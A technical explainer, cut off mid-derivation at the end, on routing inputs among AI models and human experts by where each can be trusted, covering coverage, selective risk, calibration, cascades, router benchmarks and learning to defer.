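# Routing tasks among AI models and people by where each can be trusted

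## What routing by trust is and how its errors are counted

Routing by trust combines several AI models, and often people, into one system. Each input (a question, a scan, a sensor reading) goes to a model or person already checked for reliability on that kind of input. If no model has passed that check, the system hands the input to a person or declines to answer. The idea predates modern AI. Engineers working on character recognition in the 1950s already had rules for setting doubtful characters aside. Routing by trust suits any task where a model does well on most inputs and badly on some, as long as the inputs it handles badly can be identified by measurement before the system gives its answer.

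Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a system of this kind from two language models and a human expert, and tested it on general and medical exam questions. A small model answers each question first. In one of the variants they compared, the system then asks the model whether that answer is correct, and uses the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" as a raw confidence score. The system uses a hundred questions with known answers to convert this score into an estimated chance that the answer is right, and to measure how uncertain that estimate is. If the chance is high and the uncertainty low, the system returns the answer. If the chance is too low, a model eight times larger answers the question afresh. If the uncertainty is too high at either stage, the question goes to the human expert.

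### The parts of a routed system

An *expert* is any model or person that can receive an input, so this system has three. The *router* is the rule or model that decides which expert handles an input. Here it is just a few thresholds on confidence and uncertainty. To *defer* is to pass an input to another expert instead of answering it. A model's *trusted region* is the set of inputs on which someone has checked it and on which it may answer.

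A score and a cut-off usually define a trusted region, which seldom has a simple description such as "arithmetic questions". In *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026), a general language model read written descriptions of lung nodules and estimated the probability that each was malignant. Its trusted region consisted of every nodule whose estimate, after correction on held-back cases, was at least a set distance from one half. Nobody could list those nodules beforehand, but a program can compute whether any given nodule falls inside the region. The language model decided 76.5% of cases. The rest went to a second expert, a neural network trained on the scans themselves, which was a specialist with different evidence rather than a larger version of the language model.

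The remaining part is the *fallback*, which is what the system does when no model accepts an input, a check fails or a safeguard blocks the first model. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) contrasts research on learning to defer, where the fallback is usually a human expert whose accuracy the method models explicitly, with ranking and recommendation systems that revert to a default ranking or withhold the automated action. In a physical system, the fallback may be a simpler controller with a known safe range.

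### Cascades and pre-call routers

The system of Fanconi and van der Schaar is a *cascade*, which tries models in a fixed order, and each model either answers or passes the input on. A *pre-call router* chooses where to send the input before any model has answered, using the input alone. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) use this distinction to sort the research on language models and find that working systems often combine the two.

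A cascade has more information than a pre-call router when it decides, because it already has a draft answer and the probabilities behind it, but it incurs the cost of every model it calls. A pre-call router incurs the cost of only one model, but it must predict from the wording of a question whether that model will get it right. The builder of a cascade, unlike the builder of a pre-call router, must also decide whether an early model may send an input straight to a person or whether the input must pass through every model first. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) notes that a builder can add refusal by the last model afterwards, as a filter on its output, whereas refusal by an earlier model requires access to the cascade's internal logic. Fanconi and van der Schaar allow refusal at both stages.

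### Saving money and limiting errors

Most research on routing between language models aims to save money. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), for example, a thousand questions cost about 30 cents of processor time with the small model and $2.44 with a larger one. Such a router succeeds if it lowers the cost while keeping average quality close to the larger model's.

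Routing to limit errors starts from a ceiling instead. The difference shows in what the designer minimises. Fanconi and van der Schaar minimise a weighted sum,

$$P(\text{error and no abstention}) + \lambda_c\,E[\text{cost}] + \lambda_a\,P(\text{abstention}),$$

where the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_a$ set the price of computation and of calling in the person. Nothing in the sum has a cap. Raise the price of the person's time and the best solution will tolerate more errors. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, work with a fixed contract: the error rate among answered requests must not exceed one number, the share of requests answered must not fall below another, and cost matters only among routers that satisfy both.

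The two aims can still conflict. Hu and colleagues took recorded answers and costs from 19 families of tasks, picked the cheapest router that met the contract on an audit sample, and tested it on new data. It violated the contract in 32% of deployments. Cheap routers tend to be close to the contract's limits, and choosing the cheapest one that passed favours those that passed by luck.

Some routers are designed to prevent harm rather than error. Several AI companies, for instance, now screen requests or outputs for danger in their own products. The method below for counting errors also applies to these routers if "harmful" replaces "wrong".

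### Coverage, selective risk and error contribution

Three quantities describe how an expert performs inside a system. The *coverage* of expert $k$ is the share of all inputs that it answers:

$$c_k = P(k \text{ answers}).$$

Its *selective risk* is the error rate among the inputs it answers:

$$r_k = P(\text{wrong} \mid k \text{ answers}).$$

Its *error contribution* is the share of all inputs that it both answers and gets wrong:

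$$e_k = P(k \text{ answers and is wrong}) = c_k \times r_k.$$

Selective risk and error contribution count the same mistakes over different denominators, and only error contributions can be summed across experts. Each input gets its final answer from at most one expert, so the share of inputs the system gets wrong is $e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_K$. Dividing that sum by the system's total coverage gives the system's selective risk. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* to split one overall error budget among the stages of a cascade.

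Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests. Model A answers 600 of them and gets 12 wrong. The other 400 go to model B, which answers 300 and gets 15 wrong. A person answers the last 100 and gets 4 wrong.

| Expert | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Error contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2% | 1.2 points |
| Model B | 300 | 15 | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
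| Person | 100 | 4 | 10% | 4% | 0.4 points |
| Whole system | 1,000 | 31 | 100% | 3.1% | 3.1 points |

The system errs on 3.1% of requests. Neither the sum of the three selective risks (11%) nor their average (3.7%) is meaningful. The contributions also show where improvement would help most. Halving B's error rate would lower the system's error rate by 0.75 percentage points, while halving the person's would lower it by 0.2.

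A's lower selective risk doesn't show that it is the best of the three, because each handled different requests. B received only the 400 requests that A had passed on, presumably the harder ones, and the person received what was left after both. B might well make fewer errors than A on the 600 requests A answered, but the table doesn't show whether it would, because B never answered them.

The error rate also depends on whose errors are counted. Without the person, the two models together cover 90% of requests, with 27 errors among 900 answers, a selective risk of 3.0% and a contribution of 2.7 points. Sun and colleagues count in roughly this way. An input that every model rejects adds nothing to the risk they control, even though their cascade still returns the most confident of the rejected answers, which may be wrong. They report accuracy over all delivered answers separately. *READY or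 Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in companies, instead treats human review as part of the system under evaluation. The figure that matters to someone receiving the answers is 3.1%, because it includes the fallback's errors.

Selective risk means little without coverage, because a classifier can reach zero risk by rejecting everything, as El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) observe in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, for example, the small model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong when it answered all of them, but only 2.6% (25 of 975) among the 80% it was most confident about. The least confident fifth contained 64 of the 89 errors, so about one in four of those answers was wrong. The most confident 35% (427 answers) had no errors, but a true error rate of 0.7% would still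 produce no errors in 427 answers about one time in twenty.

### Calibration sets and exchangeability

These counts describe past requests. To estimate errors on new ones, a designer needs a *calibration set*, a group of labelled examples held back from training and used to set or check a threshold. The examples used for checking must be separate from those used for setting, because if someone tries fifty thresholds on the same examples, the best result will be partly luck. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore fits its confidence correction on one set of questions and measures coverage and risk on another.

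Applying results from calibration examples to future inputs requires an assumption, usually *exchangeability*, which means that the old examples and the new input could appear in any order with the same probability. The new request is then as likely as any calibration example to be the hardest of the set. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition, but a calibration set from last winter may not if the users have changed since.

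Routing makes the condition easy to miss. In the example, B's inputs are the requests that A declined. A calibration set of ordinary requests resembles all the requests entering the system, and B's selective risk on that set could be far from 5%.

### Where the ideas came from

The oldest piece is the option to refuse. The engineer C. K. Chow derived an optimal rejection rule for character recognition in 1957 and worked out its consequences in a second paper. There, Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, has the machine compute the probability of each possible class given the pattern in front of it. If the largest of those probabilities is $m$, then the chance of error from answering is $1 - m$, and the machine should answer only when

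$$1 - m \le t, \qquad t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c},$$

where $W_e$, $W_r$ and $W_c$ are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct answer. Say a misread character costs 100, a manual inspection 5 and a correct reading nothing. Answering then costs $100(1-m)$ on average, which is less than 5 exactly when the chance of error is below 5%. Chow's rejected patterns went to "rescan or manual inspection", a fallback in the present sense, and the rule divides all possible patterns into an acceptance region and a reject region.

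Every accepted pattern has an error chance of at most $t$, so the selective risk can't exceed $t$ either. Chow also showed that $t$ is the marginal rate at which rejections remove errors, so with $t$ at 5%, rejecting a few more patterns removes one error for every twenty rejected.

Each additional rejection prevents fewer errors as errors get rarer. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. With the centres two standard deviations apart, a machine that always answers errs on 15.9% of patterns. By Chow's formulas, setting $t$ at 20% rejects a third of the patterns and reduces errors to 4.5% of the total. Setting it at 5% rejects another third but reduces errors by only another 3.8 percentage points.

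All of this assumes the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Modern models' estimates are often wrong, so a threshold of 5% on a model's estimated chance of error does not guarantee a 5% error rate.

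El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped the assumption of known probabilities. They named the field *selective classification*, gave coverage and risk the definitions used above, and asked what a learner could guarantee from a finite sample. They wanted a system that answers as many inputs as it can while keeping its error rate within a chosen limit, such as 2%. To rule out errors entirely, they assumed that some rule in a known list labels every input correctly, and let the classifier answer only where all the rules consistent with the training data agree. The share of inputs rejected shrinks as the data grow if the list is finite, but if it is infinite, the classifier has to reject everything in some cases.

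Cascades were developed separately, in computer vision, to save time. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) describe how fast early classifiers rejected the easy negatives in tasks such as object detection, leaving slower ones to examine the rest. For a two-model cascade, they write the total error as the chance that the first model keeps an input and gets it wrong plus the chance that the second receives one and gets it wrong, which is again a sum of error contributions.

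The 3.1% in the example comes from counting what happened to 1,000 requests. It is much harder to say whether that rate will hold for the next 1,000. How can we find the region where A's error rate is 2%, and how much evidence does that take? If A and B each come with a guarantee, when do the two combine into a guarantee for the whole system? What problems does routing itself cause, given that it changes which inputs B and the person see and gives an attacker another component to target?

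## Estimating where a model can be trusted

### Regions written down by hand

Engineers and regulators have long defined a system's trusted region by listing the conditions under which tests showed it to work, and allowing it to operate only when all of them hold. In 2018, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and only photographs taken with one particular camera. Developers of self-driving vehicles write a similar list of roads, speeds, weather and lighting, called the operational design domain.

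Such a list gives a yes-or-no answer based on facts that a person or sensor can check. Anyone can read and dispute it, and the system can apply it before running the model. It fails when its conditions omit what makes an input hard. For example, a photograph may come from the right patient and camera but still be blurred. The problem is worse for language models because the obvious categories are so broad. "Arithmetic questions" includes both single sums and long problems in which one mistake makes the answer wrong. Most routers for language models therefore compute a score for each input.

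### Thresholds on the model's own confidence

The score that takes the least computation is the probability a language model assigns to its own answer. The model already computes a probability for each token (a short piece of text) it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. But this is the probability of one particular wording, so a correct answer that could be phrased in ten ways may score lower than a wrong one that could be phrased in only one. Many commercial providers also don't release these probabilities.

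A router can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which works with any model. Or it can ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. This takes several calls, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. The two signals carry partly different information. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, combining stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers separates right answers from wrong ones better than using either alone.

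For each of these signals, the trusted region is the set of answers that score above some threshold. The router can check this only after the model has answered, which suits a cascade. A pre-call router can instead ask the model to predict whether it will succeed before it attempts the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model tested overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

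### Calibration and ranking

Those two results measure different things. A confidence score is *calibrated* if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_b) - \text{confidence}(B_b)\bigr|.$$

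*Ranking quality* asks whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). If $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen right answer and $s^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

An AUC of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

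A model's calibration does not show whether a confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them. A threshold of 98.5% would catch every error from a model that gives its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 98%, even though that model is badly calibrated.

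Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix by mapping each score to the accuracy observed on held-back examples. But a mapping that keeps the scores in order can't move a wrong answer below a right one, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 placement decisions and got 53% right, while its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. Rescaling lowered the average confidence to 53% too. The AUC was 0.64 before rescaling and 0.62 after, a difference within the noise.

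The better a model's scores rank right answers above wrong ones, the more errors a router can avoid. Suppose a model is right on 80% of inputs and answers only the half with the highest scores. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the error rate in the answered half is 13% with an AUC of 0.65, 4.5% with an AUC of 0.85, and 0.9% with an AUC of 0.95.

Calibration still matters when a router compares a model's scores with a penalty or with another model's scores. Chow's rule compares the chance of error with the penalty for rejecting, so the scores must be real probabilities. If a router sends each question to the more confident of two models, both models' scores must be on the same scale.

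### How well current models know when they are wrong

Current models differ a great deal in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six companies' models on 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, asking each question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers and got 83% of them right, so rejecting answers rated below 90 would have removed none of its errors. The same threshold would have cut the error rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 10.6% to 5.2% while keeping 97 of its answers (79%). Fable 5 was right on only 65% of the 20 answers that it rated in the eighties. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form, so the models were probably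 somewhat less overconfident than these figures suggest.

The gap between models also shows up in *ConfidenceBench*, where ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were about details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. However, the Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and ranking, so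 a designer can't tell from it which of them a model lacks.

Direct measurements of ranking vary widely. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), the stated confidence of three commercial models on mathematics questions had AUCs of 0.58 (Claude Haiku 4.5), 0.64 (GPT-5 mini) and 0.69 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash). An estimator trained on mathematics, which combines written reasoning with a model's internal features, reached 0.88. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reported AUCs from 0.64 (GPT-5 nano) to 0.92 (GPT-5), with no steady rise as models got more capable. But each model was tested on only 108 questions, and GPT-5 got only six wrong, so its AUC could easily have been quite different.

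*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, on simulated household tasks. The confidence of a 7-billion-parameter agent separated success from failure with an AUC of 0.88 across different tasks, but only 0.65 across repeated runs of the same task, where counting the steps taken so far did better, at 0.75. The agent's confidence mostly reflected which tasks were hard. The same may be true of larger systems. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor given only fixed properties of each task, before any run began, reached 0.84 on a standard set of software repairs, which is within the range reported for systems that monitor the agent during a run.

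Knowing which tasks are hard is enough to decide whether a model should attempt a given task. A cascade, however, has to judge each answer the model produces, and a high AUC across tasks is only weak evidence that it will do this well.

### Accuracy on similar past inputs

A router can also judge a model by its past accuracy instead of its self-assessment. *Combination of Multiple Classifiers Using Local Accuracy Estimates* (Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer, 1997) describes a method that finds the training examples closest to each new input and uses the answer of the classifier that was most accurate on them. This approach became known as *dynamic classifier selection*.

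Routers for language models do the same with text. An *embedding* model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar content end up close together. The designer runs every candidate model on a set of questions with known answers and stores the results. When a new question $x$ arrives, the router finds its $k$ nearest stored questions, $N_k(x)$, and estimates the accuracy of model $m$ as its share of right answers among them:

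$$\hat p_m(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} R_{im},$$

where $R_{im}$ is 1 if model $m$ got question $i$ right and 0 otherwise. A cheaper variant sorts the stored questions into clusters once and keeps one accuracy figure per model and cluster. The trusted region is then wherever the estimate is high enough. Adding a new model requires no training, only its answers to the stored questions.

The method relies on nearby questions being about equally hard for the model. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, argues that this holds well enough for a nearest-neighbour router to need fewer examples than a trained one. The method can fail when difficulty depends on a detail, such as the size of the numbers. "What is 17 × 3?" and "What is 17,381 × 3,942?" are close in topic and wording, but a model may get the first right and the second wrong.

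Error rates estimated from small neighbourhoods are imprecise, even when the questions in them are alike. Suppose a model got 18 of the 20 nearest questions right. Its estimated error rate is 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. Even if it had got all 20 right, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate would be almost 14%.

A router that searches for good regions makes this worse. Imagine 64 clusters with 20 labelled questions each, and a model whose true accuracy is 80% in every one of them. The chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 right in a given cluster is

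$$0.8^{20} + 20 \times 0.8^{19} \times 0.2 \approx 6.9\%,$$

so about four of the 64 clusters will show an accuracy of 95% or more by luck. A router that trusts the model only where its record is at least 95% will choose exactly those clusters, and the model will go on to err there 20% of the time. Comparing models has the same problem. If one model is right 90% of the time, another 80%, and their errors are independent, the worse one will have the better record in about one neighbourhood of 20 in eight, and the two will tie in another one in eight.

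With 200 examples per cluster, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 95% or higher less than once in a million tries. But unless the designer collects ten times as many labelled questions, the 200 nearest neighbours will include questions that are less similar to the new one. Designers can use finite-sample bounds to work out how many examples a region needs before they can rely on its error rate.

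### Classifiers trained to predict success

A designer can train a second model to predict whether the first will be right, instead of looking up neighbours. The training examples are past inputs, each labelled with whether the first model succeeded. The second model then estimates the probability of success for any new input, and the trusted region is again all inputs whose estimate is above a threshold.

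The classifier can be very simple. In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) chose between a cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, and GPT-4, both old by now, using logistic regression on text embeddings. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding and converts it into a probability. Its AUC was 0.68 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 0.58 on grade-school mathematics problems. A question's subject seems to help predict whether the cheap model can handle it. The mathematics problems all share one subject, so the subject no longer helps, and the embedding contains little other useful information.

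Other designs read the internal activations of a language model as it processes the question, before it writes anything. These activations may carry more information about difficulty than an embedding built to capture meaning. They can come from a different model than the one that answers. *LLM Router* (2026) describes using an open model's activations to predict the success of closed models, whose internals outsiders can't see.

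A classifier's threshold needs as much care as its training. By October 2026 several companies, including OpenAI, were selling small "decision models" for fast classification. Husain and Saha (2026) note in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave the threshold at its default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

### How the label changes the region

Trained classifiers and neighbour counts both depend on what the designer records as a success. Suppose a cheap model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a stronger model answers 200 of the other 300 correctly. Both fail on the last 100.

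If the label is "the cheap model was right", a perfect router trusts the cheap model only on the 700 questions it gets right. Uddin and Bauer instead label an input unsafe only if the cheap model errs where the stronger one would not. A perfect router then trusts the cheap model on 800 questions, including the 100 that both models get wrong, so the cheap model errs on 12.5% of the questions it is trusted with. That makes sense for saving money, because paying for the stronger model wouldn't have helped with those 100. But if the system has to limit errors, those 100 are the questions that most need to go to a person.

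*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps this case separate. It labels each question with the set of every model that answers it correctly. When that set is empty, the right choice is a "null" model, which means abstaining. A router trained on either of the other two labels alone can't tell the 200 questions from the 100, or the 700 from the 100.

Preference labels record which of two answers people liked better. A strong model can win the comparison even when both answers are correct, for example by explaining its answer more clearly. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three routers trained on 80,000 human comparisons and 120,000 synthetic ones judged by GPT-4. The routers sent between 98% and 100% of problems with a single arithmetic operation to GPT-4o, although a small model could handle them just as well. They had apparently learned to send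 mathematics to the strong model. Such a router wastes money on easy arithmetic, and it may also send writing tasks to the small model because people liked its style, even if nobody checked its facts.

### Whether elaborate routers beat simple ones

Researchers have proposed routing methods far more complicated than a neighbour count or a logistic regression. Because each paper tended to use its own models and test questions, the claimed improvements were hard to compare. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *LLMRouterBench* to test such methods under the same conditions. It covers ten routing methods, 21 datasets and 33 models (20 small and 13 large).

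With the small models, the four leading methods performed almost equally well, even though one of them, MODEL-SAT, has about 14 billion trainable parameters and another, Avengers, trains no neural network. Avengers sorts questions into 64 clusters and looks up which model did best in each. Replacing the embedding model with much weaker ones made no significant difference. All four methods scored close to a rule that picks the best model for each dataset, which suggests that they had mostly learned to distinguish mathematics, code and general knowledge. They did badly where the choice of model mattered most. For example, on the 12% of test questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, Avengers chose a model that answered correctly only 25% of the time.

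With the large models, the best routers beat the strongest single model, GPT-5, by up to 4% in average accuracy, while several others scored below it. The commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from a different pool of models. A version of Avengers had the best trade-off between accuracy and cost, but some of the people who built the benchmark had also developed Avengers, so the result needed outside confirmation.

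*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. A plain nearest-neighbour router finished within 0.35 percentage points of the best method on all five. To test whether the trained routers were just short of data, Lu, Zhang and colleagues fully retrained eight of them with a larger text encoder and 300,000 labelled questions instead of 23,000. The eight improved by an average of 1.24 points. Nearest neighbours, given the extra data and the larger encoder, matched their average.

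All of these routers score far below an "oracle" that picks a correct model whenever there is one, by 11 to 29 points in the study by Lu and colleagues. Both benchmarks treat the gap as room for improvement, but Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, object that the oracle relies on knowing which answers were right, which nothing in a question may reveal in advance. If eight models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time, so the oracle would score 90%. Lu and colleagues checked for such luck by sampling each model ten times and taking the majority result, and 93% of the gap remained. This check addresses answers that vary from one run to the next, but it can't detect a model that makes the same lucky guess every time.

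The evidence so far favours starting with a simple router and working on better inputs. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) finds that simple classifiers can compete with more complex routers when they read a language model's activations. Lu and colleagues suggest showing the router part of a model's attempted answer, which would bring a pre-call router closer to a cascade. However, these benchmarks score average accuracy and cost. A router that is poor at choosing between models may still be good at spotting questions they will all get wrong, which matters more for a system with a limit on errors.

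### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Any estimate based on past inputs is least reliable for a new input unlike any of them. A nearest-neighbour router always finds 20 neighbours, however far away they are, and a trained classifier returns a probability for any input. A detector of unfamiliar inputs helps by scoring how unusual a new input is compared with a reference collection. One common method measures the distance to the nearest reference examples. Another trains a model of what the reference data look like and flags inputs to which the model assigns a low probability. Neither method requires data on whether any answer was right.

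The second method has a known weakness. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such models on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

Even a perfect detector would measure only how familiar an input is. A question can resemble thousands of others and still be too hard for the model, and a strangely worded one may be easy. A detector is therefore better used to reject inputs that another method would have accepted than to define a trusted region by itself. Outsiders seldom know what a language model was trained on, so in practice they have to measure familiarity against the labelled questions used to make the router's estimates. A designer can measure the distance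 from each of those questions to its 20th nearest neighbour in the set, then defer any new input whose own 20th-neighbour distance is larger than 99% of those. This defers about one ordinary input in a hundred, and it keeps the router from trusting a model because of its record on 20 questions that have little to do with the new one.

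## Deciding which model should answer

A router that has estimated how likely each model is to be right still needs a rule for choosing between them. The rule should account for the cost of each call rather than always picking the more accurate model. It should also compare the models on inputs that are hard for the first one before passing them on, because the second may do even worse.

### The best rule for two models

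Take a cascade of two models, and let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the chances that each is right on input $x$. Calling the second model has a cost $c$, measured in errors. With $c = 0.05$, for example, the designer is willing to make 20 extra calls to prevent one error. Keeping the input with the first model costs $1 - p_1(x)$ errors on average, and deferring it costs $1 - p_2(x) + c$. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

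$$p_2(x) - p_1(x) > c.$$

The decision on one input doesn't affect the error chance or cost on any other, so choosing the model with the smallest sum of the two for each input also gives the smallest total, as Jitkrittum and colleagues prove. The same rule applies with more than two models. A designer who has a limit on deferrals instead of a cost, such as at most 30% of inputs, can rank the inputs by $p_2(x) - p_1(x)$ and defer those with the highest values, up to the limit.

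The harm from a wrong decision is the difference between the two options. Suppose $c$ is 0.05. If the models are right 90% and 93% of the time, deferring by mistake is as bad as making 0.02 extra errors. If they are right 50% and 95% of the time, keeping the input by mistake is as bad as making 0.40 extra errors. Rough estimates are often good enough because the decisions they get wrong tend to be close calls, where a mistake does little harm.

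The rule minimises a penalty but does not limit the chance of error. If the two models have a 20% and a 30% chance of being right, it sends the input to the second, which has a 70% chance of being wrong. To catch such inputs, the designer has to add another option, such as a person or a refusal, with its own penalty. If the second model is always right, $p_2(x)$ is 1 and the rule becomes $1 - p_1(x) > c$, which is Chow's rule.

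### When the first model's confidence is enough

Most cascades defer whenever the first model's confidence falls below a threshold. This rule ignores $p_2$, yet it often works well. Assuming that the confidence equals $p_1$, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the rule is as good as the best one when ranking the inputs by $p_1(x)$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p_1(x) - p_2(x)$. Both rules then defer the same inputs for any given budget.

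The condition holds if the second model is equally accurate on every input. It also holds if both models are less accurate on the same inputs but the second model's accuracy falls more slowly. For example, suppose $p_2 = 0.5 + 0.5\,p_1$. As $p_1$ falls from 90% to 50%, $p_2$ falls from 95% to 75%, and the gain from deferring grows from 5 points to 25.

A cascade can fail badly when its second model is a specialist. Suppose that on half the inputs, the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 95%, while on the other half, the first is right 40% of the time and the second 25%. The cascade can defer half of all inputs.

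| What the cascade defers | Accuracy on first half | Accuracy on second half | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Second half (low confidence) | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |
| First half (high confidence) | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Everything | 95% | 25% | 60% |

In this example, a confidence threshold defers the half of the inputs on which the first model is less confident, which makes the system worse than the first model alone. Deferring the other half would be best. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the first model's confidence is already exact. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much either, because any threshold high enough to defer the more confident half also defers the less confident half.

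Jitkrittum and colleagues produced this failure with image classifiers in 2023. Their first model recognised 1,000 kinds of object, and they trained the second on every dog picture plus a varying share of the others. When the second model had seen all the pictures, using the first model's confidence alone worked about as well as comparing both models' confidence. When it had seen only 2% or 4% of the non-dog pictures, using the first model's confidence alone did clearly worse, because it sent the dog specialist difficult pictures of other things. Comparing both models' confidence can also fail, because a specialist trained only on dogs could be highly confident about pictures of other objects, all of which it got wrong.

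Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. If some inputs have random labels, neither model can predict them better than chance. The first model has low confidence on these inputs, so the cascade calls the second model, whose answer is no better. The same happens with any question both models are bound to get wrong.

The third failure comes from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the inputs the system later receives. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small and a large classifier on data in which some classes had 500 pictures each and others only 50, then tested them on equal numbers from every class. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence poorly predicted which pictures would benefit from deferral.

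### Learning the gain from past answers

A router can estimate $p_2(x) - p_1(x)$ without calling the second model on each new input. The designer runs both models once on a set of labelled inputs and records +1 where only the second is right, −1 where only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this label at input $x$ is $p_2(x) - p_1(x)$. The designer then trains a small network to predict the label from the first model's output. Jitkrittum and colleagues call such rules *post-hoc estimators*, because the designer trains them after both models are finished.

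They also tested two variants. One replaces "right" and "wrong" with the probability each model gave the correct class. The other predicts the second model's confidence and subtracts the first's, so it inherits any overconfidence in the second model.

In the 2023 experiments, the estimators were small networks that took the first model's class probabilities as input and were trained on 5,000 or 10,000 held-out images. They outperformed the confidence threshold in all three problem cases. The improvement with a specialist was largest when the cascade deferred few inputs. The estimators gave little or no improvement when both models were general, the labels were clean and there was no shift.

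The estimators can also fail. When the dog specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and one estimator fitted its training examples closely but did poorly on new ones. If the first model's output doesn't help predict the second model's accuracy, the best estimate of that accuracy is a constant, and the rule becomes a confidence threshold again. The label is 0 when both models are right and when both are wrong, so it can't show when to refuse.

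### Training a classifier to work with an expert

Post-hoc estimators take both models as given. *Learning to defer* instead trains a classifier and its router together, using records of an expert's past decisions. The expert is often a person, who may have information that the classifier lacks.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) illustrates the case for joint training with an example. The inputs fall into two groups, and the classifier is too simple to handle both. If the expert handles the larger group perfectly, the classifier should ignore that group and learn the smaller one. A classifier trained alone will compromise between the groups and may do badly on both.

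Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's answer, $m$ the expert's answer and $y$ the correct one. The router $r(x)$ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the classifier answers. The combined loss is the total error rate, again a sum of error contributions:

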